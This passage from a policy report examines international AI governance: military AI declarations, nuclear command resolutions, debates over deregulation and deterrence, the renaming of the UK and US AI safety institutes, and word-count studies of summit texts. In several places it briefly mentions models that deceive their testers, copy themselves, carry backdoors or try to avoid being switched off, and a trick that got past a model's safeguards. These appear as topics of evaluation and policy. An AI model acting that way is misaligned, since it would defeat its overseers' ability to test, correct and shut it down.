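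The G20 is an attractive but difficult forum because its members include both the United States and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of both countries. Britain has not asked for a new international body, which may make US support easier to win. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other governments.

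If the G20 adopts clear language in 2027 on keeping control of AI, it will be hard to argue that economic forums cannot address the subject. That argument will look stronger if "trust" and "adoption" replace "control" in the draft, as happened to the Hiroshima Process at Kananaskis.

### Control in military declarations

Diplomats who discussed military AI used to concentrate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2023 they have paid more attention to other military uses, such as planning, intelligence and logistics, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023.

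At The Hague in February 2023, more than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a Call to Action. They acknowledged concerns about unreliable systems, human involvement and unintended escalation, in which a conflict grows more violent than either side wanted. They also warned that adopting AI too slowly could put a military at a disadvantage, a competitive argument that would also fit a document on industry.

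The United States used the same meeting to launch its own Political Declaration. By the following March more than 50 states had endorsed a revised version, most of them European, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). Under the declaration's guidelines, senior officials should oversee systems whose failure would have serious consequences, and operators should have enough training to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. Armed forces should be able to detect unintended consequences and to switch off systems that show "unintended behavior".

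That last phrase has a wider and more ordinary meaning here than loss of control. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the guidelines cover everything from weapons to payroll. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration. Their example of a safeguard is the automatic self-destruct system on a space rocket. They have in mind a malfunctioning machine that its owners can turn off, and do not discuss a system that tries to avoid being turned off.

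NATO members had adopted nearly the same formula in their 2021 AI strategy, which they revised in July 2024. One of its six principles, "governability", requires that people can detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Both texts closely follow ethical principles that the US Department of Defense had published in 2020. The similarity is therefore better evidence of American influence on defence forums than of how those forums approach AI in general. The 2024 revision treats generative AI mainly as a useful tool and a source of disinformation.

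In Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed a fuller document, the Blueprint for Action, this time without China. The risks listed in REAIM (2024) include arms races, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict. The countries wanted to stop AI from helping states or terrorists acquire weapons of mass destruction, an aim similar to what ministers had written at the civilian summit in Seoul in May. The countries also said that responsibility could never pass to machines and that none of this should hamper research and innovation.

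The third summit, at A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, produced a document called Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026). Its opening paragraph lists "loss of control" alongside miscalculation, bias and escalation. The document later urges governments to test systems rigorously and to consider "emergent behaviours", abilities or habits that appear without anyone designing them. It also urges them to anticipate advances that may outpace methods of assurance, including artificial general intelligence "or even Artificial Superintelligence".

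| Text | Human control | Escalation | Nuclear command | Unintended behaviour | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | A concern to address | Named | Not named | Unreliable systems | Not named |
| US-led Political Declaration, November 2023 | Human chain of command, trained operators | Not named | In the February draft only | Ability to switch systems off | Not named |
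| NATO strategy, 2021 and 2024 | Appropriate human–machine interaction | Not among the principles | Not among the principles | Ability to switch systems off | Generative AI as a tool and a source of disinformation |
| REAIM Blueprint, September 2024 | Judgement and control over the use of force | Named, with arms races | Human control over nuclear use | Malfunctions and design flaws | Not named |
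| General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Demanded for nuclear systems | Accidental nuclear use, less time to decide | The whole subject | Malfunctions and hallucinations | Not named |
| REAIM Pathways, February 2026 | AI should support human judgement | Named, with crisis communication | Not named | Emergent behaviour | Superintelligence, as a problem for testing |

None of these texts treats a frontier model as dangerous in itself. Military officials see danger in using a system for a task it can't do reliably, or in a rival's misreading of what it does. The 2026 passage on superintelligence comes closest, but it is about the risk that armed forces will be unable to test such systems properly, not about whether anyone should build them. No military text in the table covers a laboratory losing control of an experimental model in its own data centre, and the civil-use Paris statement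 of 2025 also omits that danger.

### Nuclear command

Governments have reused one sentence about nuclear weapons in several forums. Britain, France and the United States promised in a joint 2022 paper to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The United States put the sentence in the first draft of its Political Declaration, as the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* reported in February 2023.

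No other country publicly signed that draft. The United States removed the nuclear sentence from the new version it published in November, and dozens of governments then joined. The sentence may have deterred them earlier, but the United States also had nine more months to persuade them. CNAS urged the United States to keep seeking agreement on the nuclear point. In 2024 the sentence returned, almost word for word, in the Blueprint, which more than 60 countries accepted. The Pathways omitted it two years later.

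In December 2025 the UN General Assembly devoted a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, to AI in the systems governments use to command nuclear forces. Its supporters demanded human control and oversight of these systems. They said AI could shorten the time for decisions, and that malfunctions, intrusions or biased data could lead to "hallucinations" (confident but false outputs) and then to accidental nuclear use, which they called "catastrophic".

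The Assembly's four resolutions and agreements on civilian AI contain nothing as stark. The nuclear resolution came through the First Committee, where disarmament diplomats drafted it in the language of catastrophe. The same 193 governments avoided that language when the subject was development. But the voting also differed. The nuclear resolution's sponsors did not need consensus, and it passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Russia and the United States were among those against.

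*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, points out that all the nuclear-armed states voted no or abstained. It says this is because they do not want anyone to set conditions on their arsenals. The refusal does not mean that they intend to let AI launch missiles. The resolution refers to the British and French promise of human control, and to a similar affirmation by China and the United States in November 2024. Governments are apparently more willing to make this promise in their own words than to accept it as a demand from others.

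### Votes in New York and talks in Geneva

The American votes on the Assembly's other resolution on military AI clearly show how an election can change a country's position. In 2024 the United States voted for a text, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, that encouraged governments to examine the opportunities and risks. In November 2025 it voted against a similar text in the First Committee, alongside Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The text passed by 166 votes to 5. The United States said the resolution might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

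The committee, its mandate and most of the subject were the same in both years, so the change of administration is by far the most likely cause. However, the 2025 version added a three-day meeting in Geneva, which gave the Americans something new to object to. They objected to governance and said little about whether the dangers were real.

The UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) summarises governments' submissions on both challenges and opportunities. Because the report summarises their views, governments don't have to agree on wording or endorse each other's lists.

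Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so objections can hold back the wording even when everyone agrees that the subject belongs there. In November 2026, they agreed in Geneva to spend two more years working on a possible accord, although seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting proper negotiations. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Most countries wanted more. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* indicates the level of support in the UN General Assembly in New York, where one objector cannot stop a text.

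### Two texts in February 2026

The A Coruña summit took place on 4 and 5 February 2026, and the civilian AI summit in New Delhi issued its declaration about two weeks later. At least seventeen governments endorsed the documents from both summits, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Kenya and the Philippines. They warned of loss of control, escalation and superintelligence in the A Coruña document, but the New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "risk".

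Seventeen governments are unlikely to have changed their minds in a fortnight, and the technology had barely changed, so this is some of the strongest evidence that the occasion affects which dangers governments write down. Specific language can also discourage countries from signing. Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed during the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, though the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45. About twice as many countries endorsed the New Delhi text, including the United States and China, so Indian drafters may have left out risk to gain signatures rather than because the setting was economic.

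RSIS suggests other reasons for the low number of signatures in Spain, including delays, worse relations between China and the United States, and tension between Washington and Europe. The governments at A Coruña had removed the nuclear clause, probably the hardest sentence for nuclear powers to accept, and still lost American support. This suggests that milder wording does not always bring more signatures.

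### Whether the two agendas have merged

The difference between economic and security forums may matter less if governments now treat economic strength as a form of national security. The ten Pax Silica governments declared in November 2026 that they do, and the American deal with Malaysia has a section called "Economic and National Security". On the security side, the REAIM signatories promised to protect innovation and warned against adopting AI too slowly.

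*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that officials and companies have joined the security and economic agendas to resist regulation. They argue that whoever leads in AI will be safer and that rules slow a country down, so a patriotic government removes them. Abiri calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds it in JD Vance's Paris speech, in submissions by OpenAI and Google to the US government, and in a failed attempt in Congress to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. He also thinks it explains why international cooperation produces little beyond weak declarations of principle.

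He sets aside whether there is an arms race and asks whether giving up regulation would help a country win one. He argues that it would only if three assumptions all hold.

The lead has to last, and Abiri argues that AI spreads too fast for that. Abiri cites a fall in the gap between the best American and Chinese models from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The figures come from a public leaderboard where users vote for the answers they prefer. It covers released models and provides little information about those that laboratories hold back, so it is weaker evidence about the lead that a defence ministry would care about most. A lead of a few months could also matter a lot if AI began to improve itself quickly.

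The case against AI rules assumes that they slow innovation substantially. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and points to environmental standards, which he credits with helping to create electric-car makers such as Tesla and BYD. But much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, and some AI rules would be more intrusive than emission limits. A compulsory delay before release, for example, slows a company by design. His point is stronger for measures like security standards and incident reporting, which a careful company would want anyway.

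Finally, the case for speed depends on it making the country safer on balance. Abiri expects deregulation to leave countries open to cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term. In the medium term, it would give small groups access to help with biological weapons, and in the long term, it would encourage states to deploy systems they cannot control. He argues that each country that races makes the others race, which leaves all of them less secure.

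However, security officials have not always argued against regulation. The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 restrained a leading American company in the name of national security. Abiri describes a common use of the merged language, but it can also justify strict controls when the feared adversary is a foreign user.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) present the connection as a good thing. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their strategy has three parts that they expect to reinforce one another.

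Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy with three parts. The first is deterrence. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would threaten every other state, whether it succeeded or lost control of the system. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by striking its data centres. The strategy calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and compares it to nuclear deterrence. The second part is nonproliferation, which means keeping chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. The third is competitiveness, which calls for countries to make advanced chips at home, attract AI scientists, adopt AI in their armed forces and write laws for AI agents.

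On this view, chip factories matter for both prosperity and defence, because so much of the world's production is in Taiwan, where China might one day interrupt it. Knowing where the chips are helps with both trade policy and counterterrorism. Loss of control over AI is, on the same view, a security threat in its own right, alongside rival states and terrorists, so it can be discussed in the terms defence ministers use for those two. None of the military declarations goes as far as treating loss of control this way.

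Deterrence is the weakest part of the strategy. It works only if governments can tell when a rival's project has become dangerous and can sabotage it without starting a war. Detecting the danger is difficult when the evidence is on a company's servers. A strike on a data centre is a clear example of the miscalculation and escalation that the REAIM signatories fear. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement needs care, and recommend agreeing on steps of escalation, being more open about data centres, and building them away from cities.

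Abiri disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Neither side wants an unrestrained race, and the export controls and chip tracking in *Superintelligence Strategy* are forms of regulation. Their dispute is over what competing involves. A country can build factories and use AI widely while requiring strict safety testing, but it probably can't combine such testing with a race to superintelligence, because a rival may catch up during each month of testing. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage to discourage that kind of race, while Abiri relies on law.

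The merging of security and economic agendas has already affected which forums can act. When China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American export restrictions on advanced chips, the United States replied that national security was not a suitable subject for trade disputes. WTO panels have held since 2019 that they can review such claims to some extent, but Washington rejects that view. A government can thus put its chips and models beyond the reach of trade rules by describing them as security assets, and a country that has lost access to them has to seek a remedy elsewhere.

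## Safety institutes renamed for security and innovation

During 2025 the British and American AI safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names, as did the international network that connects them. An institute has staff, a budget and a programme of tests, so what it does after a renaming is a better sign of whether new language has changed the work itself than the wording of a declaration, which governments can change without doing anything else differently.

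### Britain: security replaces safety

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out the institute's original mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Researchers would test models for abilities that could help attackers, effects on society, weak safeguards and loss of control. The effects on society included biased answers, discrimination, breaches of privacy and damage to democracy. Tests for loss of control would check whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to human attempts to intervene. The institute could not block a release and would not certify any model as safe.

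Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name, AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised jobs and prosperity, then added that none of it was possible without mitigating AI's risks.

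The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists as priorities chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and the institute would assess frontier AI with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

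Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The 2023 paper gives them some support, since it put the risk of AI helping attackers first and included both safety and security in the institute's scope. An entry in the OECD's policy database, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), therefore wrongly treats the new name as broadening the mandate to cover both. But Kyle was dropping the department's 2023 promise to test models for bias and discrimination.

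The press release does not mention loss of control. Kyle raised it again ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) told her that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He thus described the institute differently to a security conference and to a parliamentary committee. The two forums' different purposes could explain this, though he may have been answering critics of the announcement.

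### The United States: standards and innovation

The Biden administration set up the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In May 2024 the department published the institute's strategic vision, which was based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, wanted the rules for AI to come from societies that uphold "human rights, safety, and trust".

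The language changed within months of Donald Trump's return to office. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had told the institute's outside research partners to drop references to AI safety and fairness and to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". On 3 June Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) complains that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but gives CAISI a mandate that is largely about national security. CAISI is to make voluntary testing agreements with companies and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It is also to assess rival countries' AI systems, which might contain hidden backdoors,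 and act as industry's main contact in the government. Abroad, it is to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and help secure American dominance of international standards.

The list omits rights and loss of control. The word "demonstrable" seems to exclude dangers not yet observed, which in June 2025 included much of what researchers feared about loss of control. CAISI must look for "covert, malicious behavior", but in adversaries' systems. A Chinese model that deceived its testers would clearly fall within the mandate, but it is much less clear that an American one would.

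*Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) argued that the new name marked a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement by MacKenzie from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the institute's core mission as continuing with bipartisan support. Both are partly right. The institute still tests for weapons and cyberattack risks, but officials who used to promote safety abroad now also have to oppose other countries' rules.

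### The network: measurement

Governments had agreed in Seoul to connect their institutes, and ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the members discussed AI-generated content, risk assessment and the testing of foundation models, the large models on which many applications run. More than $11 million went to research on AI-generated content.

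In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on the science of testing, with Britain as coordinator. The new name contains neither "security" nor "innovation". "Measurement" may have been the easiest word for the members to agree on, since the American agency had dropped "safety" from its name while the Canadian and Singaporean institutes had kept it, but this is a guess.

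The network's later work fits its name. In mid-2026 members completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It gives advice on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper logs, but leaves each government to decide which dangers to test for.

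| Body | Earlier mandate | Later mandate | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Misuse, effects on society, safeguards, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with loss of control in Kyle's letter | A criminal misuse team and closer work with defence and interior officials | Bias |
| American institute | The science of AI safety | Voluntary tests for demonstrable national security risks | Rival countries' AI, competition, resistance to foreign regulation | Safety as the stated purpose, and human rights |
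| International network | AI-generated content, joint tests, risk assessment | Methods for measuring and evaluating advanced AI | A British coordinator | "Safety" in the name |

### What the institutes tested

Britain's AI Safety Institute was much larger than its American counterpart. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) puts the British institute's funding at £100 million until 2030. It puts the American institute's at $10 million in 2024 and 2025, with around a dozen staff. In an early progress report, the British institute said it had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of 2024. These figures predate the renamings, so they don't show whether either institute's funding changed afterwards.

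| Subject | Britain before | Britain after | United States before | United States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Biology, chemistry, cyberattacks | The same, with a new team on crime | Biology, cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, weapons, weak safeguards in Chinese models |
| Loss of control | Models acting on their own | AI research by AI, self-copying | Skill at software and AI development | Not among the listed tasks |
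| Bias and other present harms | A programme on effects on society | Persuasion, chatbots that pose as people | AI-generated content | Political slant in Chinese models |

The institutes' work on misuse changed least. In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards. After the renaming, British researchers kept comparing models with PhD-level scientists at writing laboratory protocols. They also measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

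In September 2025 CAISI turned to foreign competitors, publishing an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This is ordinary safety testing, and useful to anyone who plans to use the models. But CAISI also counted how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, so it was still testing for bias when it came from a rival state.

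The British institute also kept testing for loss of control. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the AI Security Institute used simplified tasks to track whether models could speed up AI development and whether they could copy themselves to other computers. The 2023 mandate had listed the same abilities.

The British record on present harms is mixed. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, joined the institute in its first year to lead work on effects on society, and some of this work survived under the heading "Human Influence". In one study, published in *Science*, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with chatbots, and the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks. Neither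 project concerns discrimination, and both study behaviour that a propagandist or fraudster could exploit, which may have helped them survive.

### Whether the label narrows safety work

Some critics say that a security label reduces safety to the misuse of AI by hostile people, and drops rights and fairness. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, accepted that addressing national security risks is an essential duty of government and called quick action on criminal misuse "laudable". But he objected that bias had been "explicitly cut out" of the institute's scope, and said the government still needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

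The AI Now Institute was more worried about the UK institute's new partners. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) treats the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence, where weaknesses in the models could themselves threaten national security.

On bias, the British government's own statements support Birtwistle. Kyle reassured Parliament that his department would do this work elsewhere, through a fund for reducing discrimination and a programme on checking AI systems. Seventeen months later, the department no longer existed. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet from July 2026, assigns the institute to the Cabinet Office and disinformation to the culture ministry, and does not mention bias. The programmes may continue somewhere else.

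Fairness had been losing ground for some time before the institutes were renamed, so the word "security" cannot fully explain its decline. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, bias and discrimination dominated the British debate until ChatGPT drew attention to more extreme risks, which the government then founded the institute to monitor. In October 2024, four months before the British renaming, Araujo and colleagues recorded complaints that safety institutes might neglect fairness and bias.

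The AI Security Institute still lists risks from autonomous systems among its priorities, so the critics are also wrong if they mean that only hostile misuse remains in Britain. Its present mission statement, on the government's website, is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which could cover almost anything. Fraud and child sexual abuse, which already have many victims, have gained attention. Kyle kept the present harms that criminals cause and dropped those that organisations cause by accident. The institute's work therefore covers a gang that clones voices to rob pensioners, but not a council whose software wrongly accuses poor families of fraud.

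The claim fits the American mandate better, because nearly all the dangers on Lutnick's list come from criminals, terrorists or foreign governments. But CAISI's name does not contain the word "security", and the same administration was hostile to fairness work throughout the government, so the American case provides little evidence of what a security label does by itself.

### Whether security gives safety work a patron

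Kyle's letter to Onwurah also supports the opposite view, that the security label protects work on catastrophic risk. He wrote that the country could not seize AI's opportunities without mitigating its dangers, and he placed risks from the models themselves alongside threats to the infrastructure that "keeps our nation secure". A minister who has no patience with "doomsayers" may still fund research on loss of control if officials present it as a matter of national security.

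Events in 2026 give this some support. The institute moved from a technology department to the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister. In September, Leung also became security adviser to the prime minister's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). At the end of November, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned Andy Burnham about loss of control over AI in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

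They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read part of the letter to MPs when he argued for the Manchester Compact. Here, a body with "security" in its name warned the head of government about a loss of control that involved no hostile actor, and got a response within days.

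Other explanations are at least as good. The institute already had government support when "safety" was in its name. Rishi Sunak's government founded it, funded it generously and held a world summit on AI safety. The July 2026 fact sheet justifies the move to the Cabinet Office by the need to speed up AI adoption and growth, and does not mention threats. Burnham received the letter after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real systems, and he might have listened to the same scientists whatever the institute was called.

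The AI Taskforce that Leung advises is supposed to use AI to increase growth and improve public services, so the institute's warnings now reach the centre of government through people whose main task is to promote the technology. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also announced a single package to help British AI firms grow and to protect the country from threats.

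Government backing also does not guarantee the British institute access to models, because it tests them by agreement and has no power to demand them. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, and MPs asked Burnham about it.

CAISI offers only limited support for the patron argument. It survived a change of administration that could easily have closed it, and national security was probably one reason. The protection covered work on cyberattacks and weapons, which Lutnick named, but not on loss of control, which he left out. Perhaps a security patron protects work on the dangers it already recognises as threats. In Britain those came to include runaway AI, partly because the institute's scientists had been telling ministers for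 three years that it was a threat.

### Delays and classified work

Research published after a renaming often began before it. The British *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests, and for more than half of that time the institute still had "safety" in its name. Some of the apparent continuity in the institute's work on loss of control may therefore reflect decisions by the previous government. The letter of November 2026 is better evidence of current priorities, because it concerns developments in recent months.

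Secrecy makes comparison harder. The British institute says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive. Lutnick asked CAISI to lead "unclassified evaluations", which implies that other agencies do classified ones. The Canadian institute recommends that evaluators withhold details of their weapons and hacking tests to prevent misuse. A lack of published results on biological weapons is therefore weak evidence that nobody is studying them. Evaluators have much less reason to keep tests for bias secret, so an institute that publishes nothing on bias is probably doing little about it.

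## Word counts and framing experiments

Careful readers can disagree about whether a phrase such as "potential security aspects" refers to a danger. A word count leaves less room for such disputes because anyone can repeat the count. Survey experiments measure how people react to different descriptions of AI.

### Six texts counted

The table gives uses per 1,000 words, with total uses in brackets. The texts are the G7's Hiroshima Code, the Bletchley Declaration from the UK government, the ministers' statement from the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit's February 2025 statement, the New Delhi declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs, and Government.nl's copy of the Paris Call.

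| Text | Length in words (approximate) | "Risk" | "Safety" | "Security" | "Catastrophic" or "severe" | "Growth" or "innovation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code, October 2023 | 2,425 | 20.2 (49) | 5.8 (14) | 6.6 (16) | 0 | 0.4 (1) |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 1,135 | 15.9 (18) | 10.6 (12) | 0.9 (1) | 0.9 (1) | 3.5 (4) |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 1,771 | 12.4 (22) | 11.3 (20) | 3.4 (6) | 4.5 (8) | 4.0 (7) |
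| Paris, February 2025 | 793 | 1.3 (1) | 5.0 (4) | 0 | 0 | 5.0 (4) |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 891 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 (2) | 0 | 4.5 (4) |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 877 | 14.8 (13) | 4.6 (4) | 2.3 (2) | 0 | 3.4 (3) |

The count leaves out signatories and section headings, but includes the Code's eleven numbered actions. It also includes plurals and hyphenated forms such as "risk-based", but not "cybersecurity", "safe" or "secure". These choices affect the totals. Without "risk-based", for example, Bletchley has 17 uses of "risk".

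"Risk" nearly disappeared after Seoul and came back in the Paris Call at almost the Bletchley rate. "Growth" and "innovation" stayed between 3.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 words in all five texts after the Hiroshima Code, so they did not replace the language of risk. The result depends on which words are counted. The New Delhi text uses "adoption" six times and the Bletchley and 2025 Paris texts never use it, so including it would show a clear move towards economic language.

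Counts of the word "security" can mislead. It appears twice in the New Delhi text, in "potential security aspects" and "security in AI systems", and neither use names a threat. It appears once in the Bletchley text, in "food security", although governments there warned about cyberattacks and biotechnology. The counts would suggest that New Delhi was more concerned with security than Bletchley. They also put New Delhi level with the Paris Call, where one of the two uses is in the name of the UN Security Council.

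The zero counts for "catastrophic" and "severe" are just as unreliable. The Hiroshima Code uses neither word, yet it lists nuclear weapons, self-copying models and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. The Paris Call also uses neither, but it mentions loss of control. Eleven of the Code's 49 uses of "risk" come from a single action on company governance, where phrases such as "risk management policies" describe office procedure. The count for "safety" in the Seoul statement includes a mention of "social safety nets".

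Counting named dangers would be a better method. Two people would mark them independently, using written rules, and report how often they agreed. That would bring back some judgement, but readers could see how much. The sample would still be small, with fewer than 8,000 words across the six texts, and the texts would still differ in type as well as in forum.

### Words as a network

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, asked why governments that all talk about AI safety regulate AI so differently. They looked at which words occur near one another in official EU, US and Chinese documents from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

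A program joined phrases such as "high risk" into single terms. It then moved a window of fifteen terms through the texts and recorded which terms fell inside it together. Each pair received a score for how much more often the terms met than they would by chance:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

NPMI stands for normalised pointwise mutual information. P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they never appear apart.

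Guo and Zhang's figures for "safety" and "robustness" imply that the American texts contain about 2,010 windows. "Safety" appears in 280 of them and "robustness" in 15, so by chance both words would appear together in about two. They appear together in 14, which is 6.7 times as many. The base-2 logarithm of 6.7 is about 2.75, and dividing it by 7.17, the maximum for a pair this rare, gives 0.38.

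The program then linked each pair of terms with a high enough score. It also kept some links to very common terms, such as "safety", that the formula tends to penalise. Guo and Zhang used two measures of a term's place in the resulting network. Degree centrality is the share of the other terms that a term is linked to. The published values fit networks of 50 terms, so the EU's "high risk", at 0.367, is linked to 18 of the other 49. Eigenvector centrality gives extra weight to links to well-connected terms. Guo and Zhang treat it as a sign of the procedures or sectors through which a government acts.

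| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | "High risk" (0.367) | "Risk" (0.388) | *Anquan*, "safety" or "security" (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | "Conformity assessment", a check that a product meets the rules (0.455) | "Education" (0.437) | "Generated content" (0.484) |
| Term closest to "safety" | "Health" (0.517) | "Robustness" (0.383) | "Stability" (0.242) |

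Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. EU officials certify AI as a product, American officials manage its reliability sector by sector, and Chinese officials treat it as a service that must not disturb social order. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that technical adjustments alone cannot overcome it.

The American evidence is very thin. Each use of a term places it in fifteen successive windows, so a term found in only fifteen windows almost certainly occurs once. "Robustness" and "reliability", the second-closest term, each appear in only fifteen windows. The claim that American officials understand safety as technical performance therefore rests largely on one use of each word. "Finance" ranks among the top five American terms by eigenvector centrality based on six uses.

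The total of about 2,010 windows is also odd, because Biden's order alone has many times that many words. The program must have discarded most of the ordinary words before it moved the window. A window of fifteen remaining terms could easily cover a long paragraph, although Guo and Zhang chose that length to match a single complex clause.

The European result is based on much more data, since "health" and "safety" share 715 windows. But the AI Act repeatedly uses the legal formula "health, safety and fundamental rights", so the closeness of the two words may reflect drafting habits more than how officials think. The Chinese result arises partly because Chinese uses one word for safety and security.

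Guo and Zhang do not list all their documents, so readers cannot tell whether one text dominates a corpus. The most frequent American term, "automated system", appears 209 times, perhaps largely in one or two documents. They also compare a detailed statute with executive and diplomatic texts, and these kinds of text differ in vocabulary regardless of who writes them. They acknowledge that policy texts may not match what officials do, and that the study covers a short period. Trump has revoked Biden's order, so the American network is also a poor guide to what Trump's officials would say.

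### What national documents say about forums

The study contains no text from a summit, the G7 or the UN as a body, so it cannot show whether a forum changes what a government says. If Guo and Zhang are even roughly right, the United States, the EU and China could all endorse "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI while having different policies in mind. Their agreement on the phrase would then be weak evidence that they see the same danger, and its ambiguity would make it easier to negotiate.

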